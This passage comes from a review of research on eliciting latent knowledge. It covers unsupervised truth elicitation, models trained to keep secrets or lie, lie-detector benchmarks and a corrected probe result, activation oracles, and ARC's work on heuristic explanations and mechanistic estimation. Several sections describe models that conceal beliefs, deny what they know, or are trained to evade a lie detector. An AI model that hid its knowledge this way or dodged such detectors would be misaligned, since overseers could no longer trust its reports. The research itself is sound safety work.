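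The breaker would object that "what people would believe" is also a coherent concept, and that nothing in *U* makes the truth score higher. ICM's score on TruthfulQA is some evidence that the method can find the truth where many people are wrong, but better-informed people have already written down the right answers to those questions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that such methods work because maximising coherence amounts to choosing the answers with the shortest description, using the pretrained model as the code. If that is right, ICM penalises description length, and a developer who relies on it is betting that the truth has a shorter description than the alternatives in a code learnt largely from human writing.

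Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether good results of this kind depend on convenient data. They compared unsupervised methods with a probe trained on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, and used models trained on correct labels as a ceiling. Their datasets each removed one convenience:

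- **Truth is no longer the most salient feature.** When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
- **The training examples are unbalanced.** In one set of computer commands, 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, and the method then had to pick out malicious ones.
- **Some questions have no definite answer.** The researchers mixed mathematics with normative political claims, and looked for high confidence only on the mathematics.

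No method did reliably well on any of the three. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding easy labelled examples, helped only partly. To save computation, Canavan and colleagues replaced ICM with another procedure that produces labels of similar accuracy, so a defender of ICM could still ask for a direct test. But the politicians' statements come from ordinary public data, and a developer working on questions beyond human knowledge could not check which feature a method had found.

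### Models that keep secrets

The models in the previous experiments had no particular reason to hide anything. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, by contrast, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they know it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows Base64-encoded instructions but refuses to reveal them. The third answers as though the user were a woman, or in another version a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

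A smaller language model then acts as an auditor and tries to guess the secret. As a baseline, the auditor sees only a question and the trained model's reply. The researchers then add the output of an elicitation technique and measure how much more often the auditor guesses correctly. When the auditor's question asked for the secret directly, the best technique was to write the start of the trained model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Such prompts brought success rates above 90 percent for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. They worked less well for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that word in English, but success improved notably when the researchers asked for it in another language.

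Techniques that read the model's activations also beat the baseline in most settings, but by a smaller margin. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment. ARC's signs of knowledge have the same limit, because the secret doesn't help the model refuse.

Planted secrets can also make a technique look better than it is. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained two of the models without mixing unrelated conversations into the data. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the secret-word model's activations unrealistically easy to read. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated examples and reran the tests. They also warn that a secret that arises in ordinary training may be spread more widely through a network than one added by a single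 round of fine-tuning.

### Does the liar believe otherwise?

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else. A model trained to claim the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat the claim without having any belief about the sky's color. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If the models lacked those beliefs, a lie detector that failed on them may have failed because they weren't lying, and one that succeeded may have detected something other than lying.

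Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and checked that reasoning for the hidden belief. For example, one model believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. It notes in its reasoning that it knows the user's gender but should deny knowing it, and then denies it in its answer. They also tested 31 publicly available models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using prompts that told or pressured them to lie.

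Cooney and colleagues scored four detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, all four did better on more capable models, and their medians on the models the team later trained were 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 trained liars, two earlier detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50. A new probe that reads the activations after a follow-up question, "Did you lie?", scored 0.65.

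A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used that same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. They point out that every test of this kind is circular, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on liars that someone can catch in at least one setting, which excludes the predictor that ARC worries about, whose knowledge nobody can verify by any means.

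A replication by Cooney and colleagues is another reason for caution about positive results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues originally reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of lies while raising a false alarm on 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent of lies. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, about 93 percent of the probe's alarms would be false.

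Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may still help as one tool among several. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method that reads knowledge a model withholds, then shows that a model can be trained to evade it, so relying on such a method alone can fail. A developer who never trains against the method might avoid this outcome, but would have to assume that ordinary training creates no similar pressure.

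*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese language models that their developers censored before release. Three large ones scored below 30 percent for honesty, and two techniques that needed no access to their activations raised the scores notably. These models provide better evidence than models with planted secrets of how dishonesty looks when nobody designs it for a test. The results are encouraging for developers who face similar models, though the researchers could recognise the honest answers because they knew the facts.

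### Training a model to read activations

A probe gives one score, whereas ARC's reporter answers questions in ordinary language. The closest thing to that reporter in current research is an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, trained on about a million examples. Training took 10 hours on one type of graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on a newer type for the 70-billion-parameter model. The computing time needed to add a reporter therefore looks manageable, if the reporter is honest.

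*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists reasons to doubt activation oracles. Current ones invent things and answer vaguely, and nobody can verify that their answers are faithful to the other model's activations. An oracle can also get many test questions right by reconstructing the text the other model was reading and answering from that alone, without reporting anything the other model had worked out for itself.

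In the SmartVault, this would mean recovering the camera footage from the predictor's activations and describing what the footage appears to show, much as the human simulator does. Oracles may not take this shortcut, but a high score cannot rule it out unless the test asks for facts that the model worked out and the text does not reveal. Part of the usual training may even encourage the shortcut, since one exercise is to predict the words before or after the activations. The researchers propose using better conversational training data and activations from more layers and positions.

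*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model instead of using an outside reader. The persona has direct access to what the model knows, including whatever the model has learnt about human beliefs, so a breaker could describe a persona that simulates a human.

### How close these tests come to ELK

No experiment so far has all three features that a test of the problem ARC posed would need: a fact that the labellers cannot check, dishonesty that the researchers did not plant, and a training signal that rewards human error.

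| Experiment | Could humans check the fact? | Where did the dishonesty come from? | Did the model have a reason to imitate human error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues, quirky models | Yes | The researchers planted it | Partly, since Bob's errors resemble plausible human mistakes |
| Wen and colleagues, blog posts | Not well from the text alone | There was none to overcome | Not from ICM's labels, though it had learnt from human writing |
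| Cywiński and colleagues, secrets | Yes | The researchers planted it | No, training rewarded concealment |
| Cooney and colleagues, trained liars | Yes | The researchers planted it | No, training rewarded denial |
| Censored Chinese models | Yes | The developers' censorship | No, the models withheld facts that people know |

The gap in the first column is hard to close. Mallen and colleagues note that nobody can score a method on questions that human experts can't answer, because nobody has correct answers to check it against. But the blog posts show that records can sometimes supply those answers.

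The last column is easier to fix, but it has received little attention in the experiments. Concealing a fact and imitating human error are different failures. A model that keeps a secret has learnt to withhold a particular fact, and a prompt that gets around that habit can reveal it. A human simulator has no such habit, so starting its reply with "The truth is:" would only make it repeat the same human belief. A technique's success on secret-keeping models is therefore weak evidence that it would work on human simulators.

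A closer test would take a task that a model does well and train a reporter on the confident answers of labellers who lack some evidence, such as a second camera's recording. The researchers would keep the recording and first use it to check that the model's activations track what really happened. They would then question the reporter about episodes in which the labellers were confidently wrong. They would compare its mistakes with theirs to separate imitation from confusion, which the blog experiment could not do. If the mistakes matched, training on those labels would have produced a human simulator. If the reporter answered correctly instead, the developer would have learnt something about tricks that a second camera can expose.

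## Whether every behaviour of a model has an explanation

ARC wants a method that works on every plausible model. No number of good test results would provide one, and ARC's regularizers had not done so either. The idea that most excited Christiano and colleagues was to ask *why* a reporter's answers are consistent, but this needed a precise definition of "explanation". In 2022 ARC made that definition the starting point of a new plan.

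An explanation might also avoid the choice between two reporters. The SmartVault's predictor normally predicts a picture of a diamond because it models light reflecting off the diamond. After a thief tampers with the camera, it predicts the same picture because it models the tampering. An explanation detailed enough to distinguish these two cases would expose the theft, whatever the human labellers believe.

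The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) divides the plan into three tasks: formally define what an explanation is, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a particular output occurs for the reason given. ARC had some intuition about why defining and checking should be possible, but none about finding explanations, which it called the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

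People don't have to understand these explanations, because a computer would use them. ARC thinks it is unsafe to assume that the dangerous structures inside a model will make sense to humans. Avoiding that assumption removes one empirical bet, but it doesn't settle whether the explanations exist.

### More than a pattern, less than a proof

ARC wants heuristic explanations, which account for why a computation behaves as it does without proving that it must. Suppose that 11 percent of the first million digits of π were 3s, which would be 33 standard deviations above the 10 percent expected if the digits were random. Someone who only extrapolates patterns would expect the excess to continue. A heuristic explanation would have to identify something about π that produces the extra 3s, and it might imply that they soon stop.

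An explanation can fall short of a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove the pattern only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about primes.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu studied this kind of reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. One can use it to estimate how many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 17 and 19) lie below one million.

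A number near *x* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *x*. This probability is only a best guess, since every number either is prime or isn't. If *n* and *n* + 2 are unrelated, both are prime with a probability of about 1/(ln *n*)², so the expected number of pairs below *N* is

∫₂ᴺ d*x*/(ln *x*)²,

which is about 6,247 for *N* = 1,000,000. The true count is 8,169.

The estimate is too low because *n* and *n* + 2 are related. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but *n* and *n* + 2 are both odd half the time, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 4/9, but for *n* and *n* + 2 it is only 1/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Every larger prime requires the same kind of correction.

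| What the argument takes into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| Nothing, *n* and *n* + 2 are unrelated | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,248 |

The final estimate is within 1 percent of the true value. It also grows without limit as *N* grows, which is a good reason to believe that there are infinitely many twin primes. What mathematicians have proved is much weaker. According to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), the best result by September 2026 was that some gap of at most 186 between primes occurs infinitely often.

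A new observation can also overturn a heuristic argument. If *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4 were each prime independently of the others, about 500 such triples of primes would lie below one million. But one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3, so the only such triple is 3, 5 and 7.

### The no-coincidence principle

In both examples, the first estimate was wrong for a reason someone could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center applies this principle to its own heuristic arguments. It accepts that any of these arguments may fail, but claims that a more sophisticated argument would then explain the failure.

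A trained network is similarly surprising, because its loss is far lower than that of a network with random weights. If the no-coincidence principle is true, something about the network's structure explains the low loss.

The principle is too vague to prove or refute. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, therefore presents a precise version that ARC had formulated in 2023. It concerns circuits that take 3*n* bits as input and output 3*n* bits. The circuits are reversible, so no two inputs give the same output, and each gate acts on three bits. Neyman suggests building a random circuit from *n*² layers of *n* gates, with the wires connected at random and each gate chosen from the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

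The surprising property, *P*, is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros. For *n* = 3, the circuit acts on 9 bits, and 2⁶ = 64 of its inputs end in three zeros. If it scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 8 chance of producing an output that ends in three zeros. About eight of them should do so, and the chance that none does is roughly

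(7/8)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0002,

or 1 in 5,000. In general, the chance is about *e* raised to the power −2ⁿ.

| *n* | Inputs ending in *n* zeros | Expected outputs that also do | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | about 8 in 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ |

A small chance is not enough to make a coincidence outrageous, because there are a great many circuits. Jacob Hilton, another ARC researcher, points out that if something has a 1 percent chance of happening, we should expect about 10 cases among the 1,024 that 10 bits can specify. The principle applies only when chance would not be expected to produce any cases. With Neyman's construction, this is true by *n* = 17, when there are at most about *e*⁹⁶'⁰⁰⁰ circuits and each has a chance of about *e*⁻¹³¹'⁰⁰⁰ of being such a case.

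Circuits with the property nevertheless exist. One simply flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros produces an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property *P* has some such structure, and that a computer can check a short description of it. More precisely, there is a fast algorithm *V*, the verifier, which takes a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

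- For every circuit that has property *P*, some reasonably short advice makes *V* accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes *V* accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. Computers already check arguments that are far too long for people to read. In November 2026, two independent groups declared full confidence in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of code, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

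Unlike a proof checker, *V* may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Then only 2ⁿ strings of scrambled bits matter, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of breaking the property, so the property holds about 37 percent of the time. *V* has to accept advice that identifies the unchanged bits, even though this shows only why the circuit *might* have the property.

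ARC had to discard simpler versions. In one, the surprising property was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but a verifier could check that by testing a few random inputs, without any explanation. Testing random inputs doesn't work for *P* because, with *n* = 50, someone would have to try about 10¹⁵ inputs ending in 50 zeros to find one whose output also ends in 50 zeros. ARC also proved a no-coincidence principle for counting triangles in networks of points and lines, but decided the setting was too simple to be interesting.

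### What a proof or a refutation would show

If the conjecture required 100 percent instead of 99 percent, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This is the claim that if a problem's solutions are quick to check, then there is also a short, quickly checkable proof whenever no solution exists. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false, as does ARC. ARC expects its own conjecture to be true because *V* only has to detect that a circuit looks non-random in a way that could produce *P*, which is much easier than establishing that *P* holds.

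This connection makes the conjecture very hard to refute. If NP = coNP, then ARC's conjecture is true, so a refutation would prove that NP and coNP differ. It would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, settling the most famous open question in computer science. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, notes that even the 372 AI-generated results that OpenAI released in October 2026 did not include a proof that P and NP differ. A refutation that relies on an unproved cryptographic assumption seems more realistic.

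The conjecture may be impossible to prove. Neyman suspects it is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. He still thinks researchers could find a specific verifier that probably works.

A working verifier would be a step towards a formal language for heuristic explanations. But it would handle only one property of one kind of circuit, and its advice might not describe a structure we would recognise as a reason. A refutation would show that every possible verifier fails on some circuits, but it would not show that such circuits are common or that training produces them. ARC says it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable, and change direction.

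For now, belief in the conjecture rests mainly on the intuition behind Gowers's principle. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC reported that small random circuits with the property have an obvious structure that produces it, but acknowledged that large circuits could be different. One commenter thought the principle almost certainly false, because some true statements have only astronomically long proofs and the behaviour of many simple programs has no explanation shorter than running them. ARC replied that an explanation can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof. The commenter answered that any system of heuristic arguments must also fail in some cases.

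This exchange doesn't settle the matter. A program that stops after exactly 100 steps needs no explanation, because there are so many programs that some will stop then. The commenter needs an example that is too unlikely to expect even among that many programs, and ARC needs a reason why such examples never arise without structure.

A later post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption. The exact figure of 99 percent therefore matters less, but the result doesn't make the conjecture more applicable to neural networks.

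### From circuits to neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took a step in that direction in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. We can call a network's behaviour surprising only if we know what a random network would do, so they asked when a very wide network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs.

The answer depends on the activation function, which each artificial neuron applies to its total input. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0, their correlation is about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it continues to rise towards 1. A deep ReLU network therefore responds to different inputs in almost the same way. Dunbar and Aaronson show, using an approximation for wide networks, that the correlation approaches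 zero exactly when the function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The S-shaped function tanh meets both conditions, and so does ReLU after subtracting about 0.40 from its output.

They then state a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with *n* inputs, each either −1 or 1, and *n* outputs. The conjecture concerns networks in which no input makes every output negative. This property is meant to be rare, but as stated it does not seem to be. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all *n* outputs negative, so on average one input does. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 percent of random networks have no such input. No verifier can accept all of these networks and also reject 99 percent of random networks. Using only half of the outputs would probably repair the conjecture, because about 2 to the power *n*/2 inputs should then make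 all of those outputs negative.

Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They think that ARC's original conjecture, if true, is evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, they think inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That expectation needs more support, because training might avoid such circuits or favour them.

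### An explanation can exist and be impossible to find

The formal conjecture says that an explanation exists and is short enough to check. ARC's plan also needs someone to find it with reasonable effort, which the conjecture does not guarantee. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, the primes are a short explanation of why the product is not prime, and anyone can check it by multiplying them. But nobody knows a practical way to find the primes from the product alone with an ordinary computer.

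Advice that counts as "short enough to check" could still be far too long to store. For a model with 175 billion parameters, advice that grew with the square of the model's size would have about 3 × 10²² parts. Neyman thinks that advice only slightly longer than the circuit itself is probably enough.

| Claim | If it covers every computation | If it covers only the networks that developers train |
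|---|---|---|
| An explanation exists | A mathematical conjecture | An empirical bet |
| It is short enough to check | A mathematical conjecture | An empirical bet, unless developers measure the length first |
| Someone can find it at a reasonable cost | Probably false if the searcher sees only the finished program | A bet on research success, if a verifier can reject bad explanations |

A failed search for an explanation does no harm as long as a reliable verifier stops developers from trusting a bad explanation and deploying the model.

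In 2022 ARC hoped that finding an explanation would take no more computation than finding and running the model. If an explanation had fewer parameters than the model, a random search would find it at least as quickly as it found the model. A search that improved the model in small steps could improve the explanation at the same time, as long as each change to the explanation was no larger than the change to the model.

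ARC found a problem with this argument in the Game of Life. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation of some regularity might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. The explanation would then be longer than the model of the world that it explains.

ARC answers that a pattern affects the model's predictions only if it appears often enough to matter. A given arrangement of nine random cells, such as a glider, the pattern that moves diagonally, appears in about one in 512 places. A search that examines random cells will therefore find gliders about as quickly as the simulation produces them. ARC generalised this into a conjecture about all models, but had neither a strong argument for it nor a counterexample to it.

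If the conjecture fails, ELK may not be the main problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares finding explanations with training a model to distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that only tamper with the sensors. If that distinction is too hard to learn even with perfect labels, the predictor may not "know" in any useful sense that tampering is happening, in which case there is nothing to elicit. ARC suspects that an argument that the distinction is learnable would, more likely than not, also show that explanations can be found.

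### Obfuscated programs

Cryptography gives a strong reason to doubt that anyone can find explanations by studying a finished model. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs without changing what they do, is possible. If two equally long programs always give the same outputs, no efficient method can tell which one was scrambled.

Suppose two programs predict the same footage, but only one of them works out where the diamond is. After obfuscation, nobody could tell from the code which one they had. A short explanation would still exist, consisting of the original program and the random numbers used to scramble it. A verifier could check this explanation by scrambling the program again and comparing the results. Obfuscation is therefore a reason to doubt that explanations can be found, but not that they exist.

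Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces networks like this. Assuming that it doesn't would be an empirical bet, and a wrong bet would be hard to notice because an obfuscated network gives normal outputs. The Alignment Research Center instead proposes to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. The algorithms that estimate the model's behaviour would use this record as an extra input.

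This is promising because obfuscation depends on hiding the original program, and the random numbers used to scramble it, from the observer. During training, developers can see every change to the weights and every random number the computer uses. But they would need the whole history, so the proposal does not help someone who downloads a finished model.

Knowing how a model was trained is also not enough to understand it. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers can exactly reproduce AlphaZero, an AI that learnt board games by playing against itself. But using that program as an explanation would mean repeating the entire training run. ARC suggests that the advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

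ARC calls many of these ideas half-baked and says it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. It would regard continued failure to produce one as "a huge red flag".

### How much weight can explanations bear?

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on interpreting neural networks, commented on an overview of ARC's research. He objected that nearly all of ARC's plan depends on heuristic explanations, without results to justify relying on them so much. He considers them useful for reasoning about which parts of a system are independent, but he compared ARC's ambition to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata, simple grid worlds like the Game of Life.

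Vaintrob expects trained networks to have special features, such as rough symmetries or separate processes at different scales. He wants ARC to find out which independence assumptions work on real networks. For example, nobody had proposed one for how an image model produces the random texture of a cat's fur.

Hilton replied that he could not fully rebut this. He was comfortable defending the broad idea of explaining networks mathematically and using the explanations for safety, but not every detail of ARC's version. With hindsight, he thought ARC had focused too much on one specific kind of heuristic argument, and he said its research was becoming less specific.

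This makes the plan more flexible but harder to test. If one definition of explanation fails, ARC can try another, so a failed definition is only weak evidence that explanations don't exist. Critics can in principle refute the formal conjecture, but not the broad idea that Hilton defends.

Vaintrob also questioned whether a safe method has to avoid assumptions about real networks. He distinguished assumptions that training could easily break, such as some quantity being exactly zero, from assumptions that survive small changes to the system. Physicists rely on the second kind. He thinks only a new architecture or a large change in complexity could break such assumptions, and that people would notice. Relying on one would still be an empirical bet, but a safer one than trusting that a thief never fools the cameras. Researchers would first have to identify the assumption, and Vaintrob describes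 his own candidates as guesses.

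## The matching sampling principle and its tests

ARC had no benchmark for judging explanations until 2025, when it chose random sampling as the method to match. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

Averages matter for safety because the probability of a catastrophe is an average. Suppose developers have a detector that outputs 1 when a model's action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average output of the model and detector together is the probability of catastrophe, and developers could train the model to lower that probability.

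Sampling is a poor way to measure this probability when catastrophes are rare. In ARC's example, the detector outputs 1 only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew how the detector worked could estimate the three probabilities separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply them.

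### Never assume that the unseen resembles the seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants its estimates to be mechanistic, which means deducing them from the structure of a computation instead of extrapolating from examples. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but usually explains it as a rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule also covers the parts of a network. If two neurons were correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimate must not rely on the assumption that they are therefore correlated in general.

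ARC gives an example of how strict this is. Suppose a crude argument suggests that a network with *n*-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs, because it has no structural argument that the network behaves similarly on the other inputs. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is badly wrong until the estimator is given an explanation of why.

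ARC accepts this drawback because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that developers test, and developers who assume that the untested inputs are similar would trust it.

The Alignment Research Center also works through an example from number theory. The Liouville function λ(*i*) is +1 if *i* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats. For instance, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average value for the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion:

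*S* = (1/2³⁰) Σ λ(*i*).

A sampler picks *m* numbers at random, adds up their values of λ and divides by *m*. A mechanistic estimator can look at the same *m* numbers, but it starts from the heuristic assumptions that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are independent. Its initial estimate is therefore 0. Each value it computes fills in one term of the sum and leaves its estimates of the other terms at 0, so it divides the total by 2³⁰ instead of *m*.

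Suppose 40 of 100 random numbers have the value +1 and 60 have the value −1, for a total of −20. The sampler's estimate is −20/100 = −0.2, and the mechanistic estimate is −20/2³⁰, or about −0.00000002. If the values behave like independent coin tosses, *S* is typically about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, in size. The mechanistic estimate is then much closer to *S*, and a sampler would need about a billion numbers to do as well.

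The rule allows choosing the 100 numbers at random and only forbids treating them as representative. But the estimator could perform terribly, because mathematicians have proved only the first assumption. If the second is false, the no-coincidence principle implies that there is a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice.

### Stating the principle

According to the average-case form of the matching sampling principle (MSP), for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator performs at least as well as sampling on average over random instances of that architecture. A network with random weights is an example of such an instance.

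Training gives a network structure that random weights lack. ARC's main form of the principle therefore lets the estimator read an explanation, π, of that structure. Let *M* be an architecture with parameters θ. The network takes a random input *x* and a context *c*, which sets the question that the estimator has to answer. The principle claims that for every *M* there is an estimator *G*, such that for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

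1. *G* runs in time O(Time(*M*_θ)/ε²), which is about the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² samples.
2. Its error is competitive with sampling on average over random contexts:
 𝔼_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − 𝔼_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² 𝔼_c[Var_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]].
3. *G* is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² samples.

ARC's first draft of the principle had no context, so π could satisfy it just by containing the network's average output. Random contexts prevent this because there are too many answers to write down. If *c* has 50 bits, there are about 10¹⁵ possible contexts, a thousand times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

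This form states only that π exists. A "train and explain" form adds that π can be found. For every training algorithm *T*, which turns a random seed *s* into parameters, there is an explaining algorithm *E* that turns the same seed into an explanation and takes at most a constant factor longer than *T*. The inequality then averages over seeds as well as contexts. *E* would find the explanation by tracking the training run, as in ARC's answer to obfuscated programs. If finding π took as long as training the model, the total time would double. ARC considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, though it is far more than the slowly growing overhead that Christiano and colleagues hoped for in their ELK work.

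The estimator doesn't have to check that π is true. Suppose *T* tries many random settings of θ until it finds one whose average output is unusually high by chance. *E* can detect and report this, but has no short way to prove it. Requiring verifiable explanations would multiply the estimator's allowed running time by the length of θ, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical. Developers would instead rely on the average over seeds. If the inequality holds, the probability that a run's error exceeds 100 times the permitted error is at most 1 in 100. That probability comes from random numbers the developers generate themselves, so it doesn't depend on a guess about what training tends to produce.

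The principle covers every architecture and every setting of the parameters, so it is a mathematical conjecture, except that the word "mechanistic" is undefined. But it is too weak for the safety application. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁹ and the estimator has time for a million runs. The permitted squared error is then about 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator that always returned 0 would meet this standard, because its squared error would be only 10⁻¹⁸.

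ARC hopes that an estimator which matches sampling in every case will greatly outperform it on highly structured networks, including trained ones. ARC aims only to match sampling in general because some computations contain nothing more to understand. For example, suppose a circuit computes a random function of only 10 of its input bits. An explanation can identify those bits, but the estimator still has to try their 1,024 combinations. With time for 512 of them, a mechanistic estimator has about a quarter of the sampler's squared error, a modest improvement.

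### How an estimate passes through a network

The best results so far are for random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function such as ReLU. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the weights of one particular network with *n* neurons in each layer to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through it.

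Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the distribution of each layer's values by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. A version that tracks the first two orders has four steps:

1. **Describe the inputs.** Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated.
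2. **Apply the weights.** If *W* is the layer's weight matrix, the means μ become *W*μ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes *W*Σ*W*ᵀ.
3. **Apply the activation function.** Treat each neuron's weighted sum as normally distributed, and calculate the mean and variance of its output. For the covariance of neurons *i* and *j*, multiply the old covariance by *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ, where *c*ᵢ is the function's average slope at neuron *i*. With ReLU, this is the probability that the neuron's sum is positive.
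4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer.** Then apply the final weights and read off the means.

Wu and colleagues draw each weight from a normal distribution with variance 2/*n*, so a neuron's sum in the first layer has mean 0 and a variance of about 2. After ReLU, its output has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68. The second layer's weights combine these outputs unevenly, so the sums in that layer have different means. If two of these sums have means of 0.5 and −0.5, each with a variance of 1.36, their average outputs after ReLU are about 0.76 and 0.26. The estimate therefore depends on the particular network's weights.

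Step 2 adds no error, but step 3 is an approximation because the sums are not exactly normal. They get closer to normal as the network gets wider, since each sum then combines more terms that are only weakly related. Tracking higher-order cumulants corrects for some of the remaining difference. When the method tracks cumulants up to order *K*, its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ in wide networks, both in theory and in experiments.

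A naive version of the method does not achieve this. The covariance between two different neurons is small in a wide network, but a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which stays large. Wu and colleagues therefore handle terms that repeat a neuron separately. When they removed these refinements, the error stopped falling with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

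### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time O(*n*/ε²), while sampling needs O(*n*²/ε²). Ignoring constant factors, this would make the algorithm 256 times faster at a width of *n* = 256. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a required error of at most order 1/*n*².

They also tested ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With 2 hidden layers, their best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation. With 4, they had about 10 to 100 times less. With 8, they began to do worse than sampling when *K* reached 4.

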